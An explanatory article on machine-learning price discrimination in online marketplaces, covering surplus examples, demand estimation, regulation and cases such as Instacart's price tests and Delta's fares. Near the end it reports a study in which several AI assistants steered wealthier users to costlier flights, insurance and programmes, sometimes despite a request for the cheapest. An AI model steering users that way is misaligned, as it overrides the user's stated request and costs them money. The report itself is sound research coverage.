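# Price discrimination with machine-learning predictions in online marketplaces, and its fairness to buyers

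## What is price discrimination?

Price discrimination is charging buyers different prices for the same good for reasons other than the cost of supplying them. For example, cinemas sell cheaper tickets to students, and dealers in expensive goods haggle. Online marketplaces have made more precise price discrimination possible. A shop or platform that records what people search for, click on and buy can train a machine-learning model (a program that finds patterns in past data) to predict how much a particular visitor would pay. It can then set a price for that visitor or for a group of similar visitors. Economists study who gains from this, and critics question whether it is fair to buyers.

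By the economist George Stigler's definition, a seller price discriminates by selling similar goods at prices in different ratios to their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Stigler's example was a book priced at $15 in hard cover and $5 in paperback, a gap too wide for the binding to explain. Varian (1987), in *Price Discrimination*, a survey of the economic literature, preferred this definition to the usual one, selling one good at several prices, which misclassifies some cases. For example, a shop that charges more to deliver to a remote island may only be passing on the freight. If it charged the same delivered price everywhere, it would be favouring the islanders, because their deliveries cost more.

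### Value, profit and surplus

A buyer's willingness to pay, or value, is the highest price at which that buyer would still buy. It depends partly on what the buyer can afford, but Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, a briefing by two American advocacy groups, that necessity and desperation raise it too. A buyer with a high value may therefore be rich or have nowhere else to go.

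When a sale takes place, the buyer's consumer surplus is the difference between the value they place on the good and its price. The seller's profit is the difference between the price and the cost. Someone who does not buy has a consumer surplus of zero. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus profit, and it is largest when everyone who values the good above its cost gets it. The price divides the gain from each sale between buyer and seller, but it also determines which sales happen. A price above cost can reduce total surplus by excluding people who value the good at more than its cost but less than its price.

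*Fair Price Discrimination* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a market with four equally common types of buyer, who value a good at 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each buyer wants one unit, and the good costs nothing to supply, so profit equals revenue. The seller knows this mix of values but not each buyer's value, and must charge everyone the same price.

At a price *p*, the seller's average revenue per buyer is *p* times the share of buyers whose value is at least *p*. The only prices worth considering are the four buyers' values. At a price of 4, for instance, the buyers with values 5 and 6 buy and the average revenue is 2, but both would also have paid 5. The first four rows below show the result of each of these prices, averaged over all four buyers. The last row shows the result if the seller could charge each buyer exactly their value.

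| Price | Values of those who buy | Seller's revenue | Consumer surplus | Total surplus | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 6 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Each buyer's own value | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The uniform price in the example is 5, the most profitable single price. The buyers with values 1 and 2 don't buy. The buyer with value 5 pays 5 and gains nothing, and the buyer with value 6 gains 1, which averages 0.25 over the four buyers. The good costs nothing to make, so selling to the other two would have created a total gain of 3. This is the missing 0.75 per buyer, which neither the buyers nor the seller receive.

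The seller loses out too. Cutting the price to 2 for everyone would bring in 2 from one more buyer but lose 3 on each of the two who already pay 5. Cutting it for that one buyer alone would bring in the 2 and lose nothing. Varian made the general point that whenever price is above marginal cost, somebody is willing to pay more than the cost of one more unit, and a discount for that buyer alone will probably be profitable even where a discount for everyone would not be. This gives sellers a reason to price discriminate, and it is also the best argument for the practice, since the discount lets someone buy the good who would otherwise have gone without.

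Price discrimination requires three conditions, which Varian listed and the OECD's background note *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018) applies to digital markets. The seller needs some market power, because rivals would otherwise push every price down to cost. The seller also needs a way to sort buyers. Finally, buyers who pay little must not be able to resell to those who pay a lot. In the example, a buyer who got the good for 2 could otherwise sell it to the buyer with value 6 for 4, leaving both better off than at the seller's prices. Hotel rooms, flights and films tied to an account are hard to resell, while clothes and computers are easier. According to the OECD note, the ability to measure buyers' values had grown the most of the three conditions in recent years.

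### First, second and third degree

The economist Arthur Pigou sorted price discrimination into three degrees in 1920, and the labels have stuck.

First-degree, or perfect, price discrimination means charging each buyer exactly their value. In the last row of the table, the seller collects 1, 2, 5 and 6, an average of 3.5, and every buyer gets the good. The seller earns 1 more per buyer on average than with the uniform price. Of this, 0.75 comes from the two new sales and 0.25 from the buyer with value 6, who no longer keeps any surplus. Varian formally proves that a perfectly discriminating monopolist supplies the efficient amount. No buyer gains, however, because the two new buyers pay all that the good is worth to them. *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, an online tutorial from the University of Toronto, remarks that the outcome is unlikely to be equitable "unless the monopolist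 is needy".

The nearest everyday case of perfect price discrimination is haggling, which Varian found in sales of both aircraft and refrigerators. Varian argued that the perfect form is rare because sellers do not know what each buyer would pay, and because a "take it or leave it" offer is usually a bluff, since it makes sense to keep bargaining after a refusal. A website can make such an offer more credible by posting a price and declining to haggle, although a buyer who can wait and look again still has some leverage. Predictions of buyers' values reduce the seller's uncertainty but do not remove it, and perfect discrimination remains more a benchmark than a description of any real shop.

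In second-degree price discrimination, the seller offers everyone the same menu and lets buyers sort themselves, so it needs no information about any individual. Quantity discounts are the textbook case, where the tenth unit is cheaper than the first for every buyer. Mobile phone plans work similarly, with heavy and light users choosing different versions of much the same service.

In third-degree price discrimination, a seller divides buyers into groups by something it can observe and charges one price within each group. Examples are student discounts and prices that differ by country. The division is called a segmentation, and each group is a segment.

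A lecturer in an economics course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) tells students that the names "first-degree," "second-degree" and "third-degree" are unhelpful and out of order. In the lecturer's ranking, the seller knows everything about the individual buyer in first-degree price discrimination, something in third-degree, and nothing in second-degree.

Price discrimination with machine learning is mostly third-degree, with very small groups. A student discount uses one fact about the buyer, while a model can combine hundreds and may produce segments of only a handful of people each. If the segments shrank to single buyers and the predictions were exact, third-degree discrimination would become first-degree. Many segmentations are possible between a uniform price and that limit, and some leave the four buyers in the example with more than the 0.25 they get under the uniform price.

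### Personalised prices and dynamic prices

Personalised pricing means prices or discounts that depend on data about the individual buyer. Critics call it surveillance pricing. The US Federal Trade Commission also used that term in July 2024, when it ordered several pricing intermediaries to explain their methods, according to an FTC web page. Geoghegan and colleagues report that the commission's present leadership prefers the milder term "personalised pricing".

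Giving buyers different discounts counts as price discrimination because buyers care only about the final price. If a seller lists the good in the example at 6 and sends the buyer with value 2 a coupon for 4 off, that buyer pays 2 and the buyer with value 6 pays 6, just as if the seller had quoted them those two prices. Geoghegan and colleagues describe the same method on a larger scale, where the seller raises the list price for everyone and gives buyers discounts of different sizes.

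Dynamic pricing differs from personalised pricing, though the two are often confused. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, uses the term in *dynamic pricing* (2025) for prices that firms adjust rapidly and frequently as demand changes. Firms typically base these prices on current bookings, remaining capacity and the time left before travel. Standard examples are air fares, hotel rooms and ride-hailing fares. Hamilton, Collins and Olsen (2026) distinguish the two practices by the data they use in *When Pricing Gets Personal*, an article for competition lawyers. Dynamic pricing uses data about the market, so two people who look up the same seat at the same moment see the same fare, whereas personalised pricing uses data about the person, so they may see different fares.

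The line between dynamic pricing and surveillance pricing is less clear in practice. One algorithm can use both kinds of data, and Geoghegan and colleagues point out that a single price may combine several methods. Legislators have blurred the line further. New York's disclosure law, *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025), defines "personalized algorithmic pricing" as a kind of dynamic pricing that uses personal data. A bill to replace that wording, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), would define surveillance pricing separately, as using personal data to offer customers different prices. Maryland's legislators used the name "dynamic pricing" for a ban on what Geoghegan and colleagues regard as surveillance pricing.

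Some pricing practices are neither dynamic nor personalised pricing. When Ticketmaster sold standing tickets for the Oasis reunion concerts, it released one batch at one price and, after those sold out, the rest at a much higher price. Many fans called this dynamic pricing, but the CMA disagreed because the prices did not respond to demand. A shop may also show visitors different prices to learn how they react, which is known as an A/B test. If it assigns the prices at random, it does not use the visitors' data to set them. In price steering, a shop shows more expensive products to people it expects to spend more, without changing the price of any product. The OECD distinguishes both A/B testing and price steering from personalised pricing.

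Dynamic pricing can still disadvantage some buyers more than others, even when prices depend only on market conditions. The CMA notes that it favours people who can plan ahead over those who must travel at short notice, and that it would raise policy concerns if people on low incomes or with little digital skill tended to pay more.

### Buyer, seller and platform

Unlike a shop with its own website, an online marketplace involves three parties: the buyer, the seller and the platform on which they meet. The platform usually has the data, since it sees what buyers do across many sellers, but it does not always set the price.

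Some platforms set prices themselves. A ride-hailing company sets its fares, and a large retailer prices its own stock. On other platforms, sellers set the prices. Banerjee and colleagues give the examples of Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants price their own goods, and advertising exchanges, where the publisher controls the price of the space and the platform brings the advertiser. These platforms can still influence prices through what they tell sellers. Economists call a platform that does this an information intermediary, and its message about a buyer a signal.

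The example shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the platform's message to the seller. If the platform reveals nothing, the seller knows only the overall mix of values and charges 5. If it reveals each buyer's value exactly, the seller charges 1, 2, 5 and 6. Revealing the values lowers consumer surplus from 0.25 to zero and raises total surplus from 2.75 to 3.5. A platform that sets no prices can therefore strongly influence who gets the good and who keeps the gain. Most of the theory assumes that the platform knows every value exactly, which real platforms do not.

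### Two kinds of unfairness

Complaints about personalised prices tend to run together two different worries.

One fairness question is how gains are divided among buyers who value the good differently. Under the uniform price, the buyers with values 1, 2, 5 and 6 have surpluses of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the buyer with the highest value gets all of the buyers' surplus. Banerjee and colleagues ask whether gains are fairly spread among buyers with different values, and object to considering only the total gain when some buyers may be paying for the gains of others. Equality alone is not an adequate test, because perfect discrimination gives all four buyers the same surplus of zero. It is also not obvious in general which buyers have the stronger claim to a larger share, since a low value may come from poverty or indifference, and a high one from wealth or need.

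The other worry is about social groups, especially those defined by a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a 2015 ProPublica report that found a company charging more for test preparation in ZIP codes with an Asian majority. A seller can do this without recording anyone's race, because the ZIP code acts as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about the forbidden one.

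Charging everyone the same price can give groups unequal access to a good. Suppose that the buyers who value the good at 1 and 2 mostly belong to one ethnic group, and those who value it at 5 and 6 mostly belong to another. A uniform price of 5 treats the groups identically but excludes most of the first group. A seller who could tell the groups apart would earn more by offering the first group a low price and still charging the second 5. This treats buyers unequally by ethnicity, but it is also the only way the first group gets the good.

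## How does a prediction about a buyer become a price?

A seller who can tell groups of buyers apart still has to decide what to charge each group. In the usual method, called estimate-then-optimise, the seller fits a model to sales data to estimate how many buyers in each group would buy at each price, then looks for the price with the highest predicted profit. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, describe this as the work of two teams, with machine-learning staff estimating demand and pricing staff taking the estimates as given.

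### From sales data to a price

Each record in the data needs to show what the seller knew about the visitor, what price the visitor saw and whether the visitor bought. The facts about the visitor, which machine-learning researchers call features, might include location, device, past orders and items left in a cart. Refusals matter as much as sales, and sellers can easily miscount them. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) gives the example of a page that times out before the offer appears. A seller that records this as a refusal will underestimate demand.

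The model estimates demand, D(p), which is the share of buyers with given features who would buy at price p. It is also the chance that any one of them would buy. If each sale costs the seller c, the expected profit per visitor is

(p − c) × D(p)

and the seller picks the price that makes this largest. Raising the price slightly earns more from everyone who still buys, but loses the whole margin on those who leave. At the best price these effects cancel out, which means that

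p = c + D(p) / s(p)

where s(p) is the rate at which demand falls as the price rises. The markup therefore depends on how sensitive buyers are to price, as well as on how many of them buy.

Suppose a seller faces two equally large groups of buyers, A and B, and its good costs nothing to supply. Buyers in group A value the good at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the share that buys at price p is 1 − p/10. In group B, values are spread evenly from 0 to 6, so the share is 1 − p/6. The seller does not know this at first, so it shows each visitor a price of 2 or 4 at random. In A, 80% buy at 2 and 60% buy at 4. In B, about 67% buy at 2 and 33% buy at 4. If the seller correctly assumes that demand in each group follows a straight line, it can work out both lines from these shares.

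In group A, demand falls by 0.1 for each extra unit of price. The best price is 5, because half the group buys at that price and 0.5 divided by 0.1 is 5. The same calculation gives a best price of 3 for group B. A seller that had to charge everyone the same price would add the two groups' demand together and charge 3.75. The table compares the results, with money amounts for a pair of buyers, one from each group.

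| | Uniform price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price for A | 3.75 | 5 |
| Price for B | 3.75 | 3 |
| Share of A that buys | 62.5% | 50% |
| Share of B that buys | 37.5% | 50% |
| Seller's profit | 3.75 | 4 |
| Consumer surplus in A | 1.953 | 1.25 |
| Consumer surplus in B | 0.422 | 0.75 |
| Total consumer surplus | 2.375 | 2 |
| Total surplus | 6.125 | 6 |

Separate prices help group B but hurt group A more, so consumer surplus falls from about 2.38 to 2. The seller's profit rises by only 0.25, so total surplus falls too. The number of sales stays the same, but the good goes to people who value it less, because buyers in A with values between 3.75 and 5 drop out and an equal number in B with values between 3 and 3.75 take their place. With other patterns of demand, separate prices can add sales and raise total surplus.

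### Why past prices mislead

This estimate worked because the seller chose prices at random. Suppose it had instead spent years charging 4 to visitors it guessed were in A and 2 to those it guessed were in B, without recording its guesses. If the guesses were right, 67% of the visitors offered a price of 2 would have bought, and 60% of those offered 4. Price would seem to have little effect on demand, because the higher price went to people who valued the good more. A straight line through those two points gives a best price of 11, which is more than anyone in either group would pay.

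Statisticians call this problem confounding. Recording the groups would not have solved it here, since A would have seen only a price of 4 and B only a price of 2, leaving the seller with no evidence of how either group reacts to a different price. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing* concludes that historical logs are usually insufficient when past prices depended on users' hidden values, and that a platform needs at least one phase of randomised prices.

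More data of the same kind does not help either. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary campus shop that buys a hoodie for $19 and sells it for $20 on some days and $28 on others. It sells an average of 1.11 a day at $20 and 0.11 a day at $28. One analyst uses these averages to predict sales at each price and finds that $20 is more profitable, by $1.11 a day to $1.00. Another assumes that a sale at $28 would have been more likely on the $20 days than it was on the $28 days. Under that model, $28 is more profitable, by $1.36 to $1.07. Both models fit the records exactly, and the records cannot be used to tell which is right because they do not include what the same day's customers would have done at the other price.

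A confounded model can still lead to a good price, because its errors affect profit only through the price chosen. Bertsimas and Kallus tested ordinary predictive models on data about loan interest rates. In some settings they could show that the resulting rates were worse than the best ones, but in others they could not. Where profit was lost, a method that corrected for confounding recovered 36% to 70% of it.

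Randomising prices avoids the problem, because chance alone then decides who sees which price. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used this approach at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. Another option is to include in the model every feature that influenced past prices. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, could do this for a large American home decor retailer, because they had all the information its old coupon algorithm used. They also had data on 150,000 customers who received random coupons.

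Data from a single round of random prices do not stay useful forever. Once a firm starts to target its discounts, its new data reflect the targeting, which *SACO* (2025), a paper on distributing coupons, describes as a form of selection bias. According to *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026), a paper on retail pricing, the effect of a pricing engine on its own data has "no econometric fix, only an experimental one".

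Experiments cost money because some visitors see prices that the seller expects to be unprofitable. *Your Data, Their Profit* (Hedges, 2026), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by a former chief data officer of Visa, describes how firms reduce this cost. An ordinary A/B test splits visitors evenly between two prices for a fixed period. A multi-armed bandit keeps moving visitors towards whichever price is earning more. A contextual bandit does the same but also uses data about each visitor.

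### Handling many features

A firm can easily test prices separately on two groups of buyers. But 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, and no firm has enough customers to try several prices on each. To use a model, the firm has to assume that patterns found in some buyers' responses also apply to similar buyers.

Regularised regression does this by penalising complexity. Dubé and Misra used a version called LASSO, which penalises every feature's effect. This reduces many effects to exactly zero, leaving only the features that improve the model's fit enough to justify the penalty. They then refitted the model many times, giving customers different random weights each time, to see how uncertain the estimates were. The best price is the one with the highest average profit across these versions of the model, which can differ from the average of the versions' best prices.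 In the two-group example, a seller who thinks a visitor is equally likely to belong to A or B should charge 3.75, whereas the average of the groups' best prices is 4.

Neural networks can learn complicated combinations of features without anyone specifying them in advance, but using one does not always change the results. Dubé and Misra got similar results from a neural network, which they attribute to most of their features being yes-or-no variables.

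Regularisation can also shrink the estimated effect of price on demand, so that buyers look less sensitive to price than they are and the formula sets too high a price. *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022), which studies air fares, addresses this with a two-stage method called double machine learning. In the first stage, models predict price and demand from all the other features. The second stage, in its simplest form, checks whether demand was lower than predicted when the price was higher than predicted.

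### Why predicting purchases is not enough

A model can predict purchases very accurately and still be useless for setting prices. At the home decor retailer, more than 99.9% of daily records for customers who received random coupons showed no purchase. A model that always predicted "no purchase" would almost always have been right, but it couldn't have been used to identify who responds to a discount.

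A seller can correctly predict who is likely to buy and still give the larger discount to the wrong customer. Suppose one customer has a 4% chance of buying with a 10% coupon and a 4.1% chance with a 20% coupon. For a second customer, the chances are 1% and 2%. On an order worth $100 before discounts, the expected revenue from the first customer is $3.60 with the small coupon and $3.28 with the large one. From the second, it is $0.90 and $1.60. The seller should give the larger coupon to the second customer, who is less likely to buy.

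Baek and colleagues built this distinction into their model, which separately estimates how likely a customer is to buy with a 15% coupon and how much a better or worse coupon would change that likelihood. They avoided a more flexible model because it could give erratic predictions, such as a larger discount making a purchase less likely. In their model, a better coupon raised the predicted chance of a purchase in 99.5% of cases. Each day the retailer sent every customer one of five coupons, from 10% to 20% off, chosen to maximise expected revenue within a discount budget. In a randomised test on 20 million customers in 2024, revenue was 4.5% higher than with the old algorithm over an 11-day period. The gain came partly from sending small coupons to people who would have bought anyway.

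The seller also has to decide what it wants to increase. According to *FunnelCausalNet* (2026), ranking customers by how much a coupon raises their chance of buying can give a very different order from ranking them by how much it raises the value of sales. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) uses a third target, the gain in purchases per unit of expected cost. For each user, its method compares a list of coupon values and picks the one with the largest gain, or no coupon if the return is too low.

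A model's predictions can also be wrong at prices the seller has never tried. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, fitted several models to 40,507 loan offers for which a South African lender had chosen the interest rate at random. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, matched the data reasonably well after smoothing, but it predicted the same demand at every rate above the highest one in the data. By its predictions, the lender could keep raising the rate without losing any more borrowers, so the best rate was infinite. A neural network's predictions looked sensible within the range of the data but went wrong outside it.

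They solved this by using economic theory to fix the shape of the demand curve, so that demand falls smoothly as price rises, and using a neural network to estimate how steep the curve is for each borrower. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, tested a similar combination on payments that a social media platform offered people for making videos. They hid the results for one of four payment levels at a time and predicted them from the rest. The average error was 2.25%, against 7% to 44% for other methods. This is good evidence that such models can predict responses between tested levels, although people may respond differently to prices than to rewards.

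### How the price reaches the buyer

The most direct method is to show each visitor an individual price. According to Hedges, software can send data on a visitor's activity to a pricing engine in less than a second, so the price can change during a single visit. Hedges cites a patent, first granted to IBM and now held by DoorDash, for adjusting a price based on how much a user seems to know about it already, judging by their online communications. The patent is not evidence that anyone uses this method.

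Targeted coupons are a less direct way to charge buyers different prices. Baek and colleagues give examples from the ride-hailing company Lyft, Alibaba's livestream shopping service and the bicycle passes of the Chinese platform Meituan. A coupon can depend on the buyer's profile, like the nappy discount for "new parents" in the Future of Privacy Forum's policy guide *Data-Driven Pricing*. It can also depend on what the buyer has just done, such as leaving a full cart without paying.

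Some sellers set price steps for a small number of segments. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing*, did this for seat selection at a low-cost airline in the Asia-Pacific region. They used a decision tree, which sorts passengers with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are still booking or have come back later, and how many days remain before departure. Each market had at most eight segments, because the airline would have struggled to maintain more. Within each segment, a model predicted how passengers would choose among nine groups of seats at different prices. The researchers had to set all nine prices together, since a discount on one group of seats draws buyers from the others.

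The tree learned from a year of randomised prices, and the airline then tested it against its standard prices on 190,220 passengers in 48 markets between December 2025 and May 2026. Seat revenue per passenger was 11.3% higher with the tree, with a wide margin of error (1.2% to 22.9%). Most of the gain came from more passengers paying for a seat. The features the researchers disclose mostly describe the trip rather than the traveller, so the tree's prices are close to the border between dynamic and personalised pricing.

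On a marketplace with independent sellers, the platform can predict how much a product is worth to each buyer while the seller chooses the price. Hedges describes a similar split, in which companies sell retailers and marketplaces signals about how urgently a person wants something and how much they would pay.

### Language models

In 2026 researchers began to use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict how buyers respond to prices. For *LCM-Promo*, Midavaine, Fok and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small one on purchase records from the food-delivery platform iFood. The model receives a text that summarises the customer's behaviour, gives the time of day and lists possible discounts, each labelled with a letter. It gives a probability for each letter, which the researchers treat as the chance that the corresponding discount is the smallest at which the customer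 would order.

Adding up these probabilities gives a demand curve. Suppose the model gives a customer a 2% chance of ordering at full price, a 3% chance of needing 10% off and a 5% chance of needing 20% off. The predicted chance of an order is then 2% with no discount, 5% with 10% off and 10% with 20% off. A larger discount can never lower this predicted chance.

iFood tested the model for a month on customers in Brazil who had stopped ordering. Compared with the existing system, orders rose by 1% and the cost of discounts fell by 6%. The method has a weakness, however. The researchers trained it on the discount at which each customer actually ordered, and someone who ordered with 20% off might have done so with 10% off.

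Language models can also estimate how much a buyer would pay from a conversation. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) simulated 720 conversations in which one model shopped for headphones for a customer and another represented the seller. In half of them, the shopping model had a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. In the other half, it had a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. A third model then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay, an amount set in advance between $50 and $500.

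With descriptions, the guesses rose by $1.00 on average for every $1 increase in the true figure, and the typical error was $48. With secret budgets, they rose by only $0.21. Removing details about the customer from the transcripts made little difference, which suggests that the shopping model's questions and choices revealed the value. However, the customers were invented, and the researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular budget, so the guessing model may have been recognising stereotypes, which would work less well on real people.

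A seller's model could also haggle to find out how much a buyer would pay. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers started far above cost and lowered their prices gradually over several rounds. Buyers who resisted more paid less, and nearly all the possible deals still went through.

An AI assistant working for a buyer can lead them to spend more even when no price changes. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models access to the emails and personal profiles of invented users and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes from fixed lists. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same request. This is price steering, not personalised pricing. A richer traveller may well prefer a better seat, but some models steered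 wealthier users to more expensive options even when they had asked for the cheapest. The gap in recommended flight prices between richer and poorer users ranged from $92 to $198, and it almost disappeared when the researchers blocked access to financial information.

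## How common are personalised prices on online marketplaces?

Nobody has measured how many online prices depend on data about the buyer. Sellers rarely publish how they set prices, so the evidence comes from company statements, documents that regulators obtained, and shoppers who compared the prices they saw. Many companies admit that they use personal data to decide who gets a discount. There is much less evidence that they use it to set the price before discounts.

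### Early cases

In September 2000, customers noticed that Amazon was charging people different prices for the same DVDs. Amazon said it had varied its discounts at random to see how buyers reacted, and it gave refunds to customers who had paid more. If the discounts were random, this was an A/B test, but customers had no way to check.

In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the office supplies chain Staples varied its online prices by the shopper's estimated location. Customers who lived far from rival shops often saw higher prices. Hedges notes that average income was about $59,900 in the ZIP codes that got the discount and $48,700 in those that did not. Staples could have produced this gap without considering income, if its rivals had opened more shops in richer areas. The same year, the travel site Orbitz turned out to be practising price steering by showing more expensive hotels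 to Mac users, who were about 40% more likely to book four- or five-star hotels.

Computer scientists then tried to work out which facts about a shopper affected the results. Mikians and colleagues (2012) created artificial shoppers with different browsing histories and found signs of both price differences and steering. Hannak and colleagues (2014) compared what more than 300 real users saw on 16 shopping and travel sites. They also repeated the users' searches from control accounts, because identical searches can return different results for reasons unrelated to the user. Nine of the 16 sites personalised their results in some way, but this includes sites that only reordered products, so it overstates how many personalised prices. The figure is also more than a decade old.

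### Price gaps between neighbourhoods

Two studies found that prices varied by location in ways that correlated with race. One, a 2015 ProPublica report, compared Princeton Review's prices across ZIP codes for the same online tutoring course for the SAT, an American college admission test. Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said the differences reflected its business costs and it did not intend to discriminate. It could have produced the gap without considering race, for instance by charging more in large cities where many Asian Americans live. However, costs are a weaker explanation for online tutoring than for classes taught in local buildings.

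Pandey and Caliskan (2021) studied about 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago, using data that the city required companies to publish. Fares were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, and higher by about the same amount in neighbourhoods with more poverty. They were also higher where residents were younger or better educated.

Neighbourhood differences in demand and in the number of drivers nearby might also explain the Chicago result, since fares respond to both. High demand might have raised fares in young, well-educated areas, and a shortage of drivers might have raised them in poorer areas. The data did not identify the riders, so the researchers could compare neighbourhoods but not, say, a black and a white rider on the same street. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics, according to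 *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), an investigation by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Even if the fares came from ordinary dynamic pricing, people in poorer neighbourhoods still paid more.

### What pricing companies sell

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to hand over documents that shoppers never see. FTC staff (2025) published early findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics. These six had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental firms and online casinos. Some clients sold to other businesses rather than to the public.

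The tools could use a shopper's location, device, language settings and past purchases. Some also recorded details such as how far someone scrolled down a page or how much of a video they watched. The tools could combine data from several sources into a profile of one person, then sort people into segments. Clients often supplied the customer data themselves.

Some tools targeted buyers much more closely than others. One tool might use total sales of eggs to set a price for a whole group of shops, while another might use a person's browsing and purchases to decide whether to offer them a promotion. The staff gave the example of a pharmacy that sends discount codes to occasional customers who might stop shopping there, but not to regular customers who would probably buy anyway, so the regular customers pay more because they are loyal.

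The pharmacy was hypothetical, as were most of the staff's examples. The staff did not report how many of the 250 clients used personal data to set prices, or whether anyone paid more as a result. Several pricing companies described revenue gains of 2% to 5%, but those figures came from their own documents and marketing and covered tools that did much more than personalise prices. Some of the companies also denied that their tools were for setting individual prices.

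The commission voted 3–2 to publish the findings. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to releasing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". This describes the examples fairly, though the documents do show that the tools existed and that companies were paying for them. The staff said that they were still working on prices, but the commission's new leadership cancelled a planned public consultation in 2025. Spivack (2026), in *The Price is Right*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, takes this as a sign that the study is probably over. The commission did, however, publish a draft policy in 2026.

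### The Instacart tests

The most detailed recent evidence from shoppers is an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same shop, added the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices.

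In Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 people submitted prices, and the analysis covers the 193 submissions that were complete and correct. The study reports that 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23% above it. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for the same basket varied by about 7% on average.

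The shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every product. The researchers found only small differences in prices by shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, and these could easily have been due to chance.

This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to groups at random, based on the type of product and the shop's location, and that neither it nor the retailers used personal data to set these prices. Instacart called the practice A/B testing. The shoppers did not know they were taking part, and Instacart told retailers this in its marketing.

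It is less clear who set the prices. Instacart said that retailers controlled them and that only ten retailers ran tests. But Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then explained that it took Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its own costs, and had been testing how much to add, so in Target's case the platform was setting the prices.

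The investigators estimated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart said such a family spends on groceries. Instacart called this estimate "completely wrong". The estimate would be right for a family that always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. If the groups were random and changed from test to test, most families would sometimes pay more and sometimes less, and the average cost would be much smaller, though not necessarily zero, because the tests may have raised prices more often than they lowered them.

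Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It promised that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would now see the same prices, but said it would continue to offer promotions and discounts. It had told the investigators that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on those offers. The offers can therefore still be personalised, although the price tests that ended were apparently random.

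### Delta's fares

The July 2025 dispute over Delta Air Lines began after its executives told investors that it planned to use AI pricing software from Fetcherr on 20% of its domestic network by the end of the year. Delta's president had said that the software could set fares using a prediction of how much people would pay for premium products. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), three senators took this to mean that Delta would charge each passenger the most that person would tolerate.

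Delta (2025) replied that it had never used, tested or planned individual fares based on personal data. It said that Fetcherr's software forecast demand for routes and flights from aggregated data, and that Delta's analysts reviewed the software's recommendations. Delta also files its fares publicly several times a day, and customers can see prices without signing in.

If this account is right, Delta was using AI for dynamic pricing. The executive's remark is compatible with that, because an airline can predict how much passengers on a flight will pay on average without knowing anything about any one of them. Publicly filed fares would also make individual prices harder to hide. But neither letter compared the fares that different travellers saw, so the public evidence for Delta's account was mostly its own statements.

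### Ride-hailing fares

In the spring of 2026, Consumer Reports asked 174 volunteers to look up the same Uber and Lyft rides at almost the same time. Every route had several prices. The researchers sorted the fares on each of 30 routes into clusters, and on the median route the highest cluster was 42.4% above the lowest. Consumer Reports first published 49.8%, but corrected it after Uber found errors by volunteers, one of whom had looked up prices for reserved rides, which usually cost more than ordinary ones.

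The companies said that these were not the same rides. Uber argued in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that its prices can change within seconds, while the volunteers' screenshots showed only the minute. GPS errors can also place two neighbouring phones at different pick-up points, and dozens of people checking one route could look like a surge in demand. Uber added that, in the data it had seen, more than 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median.

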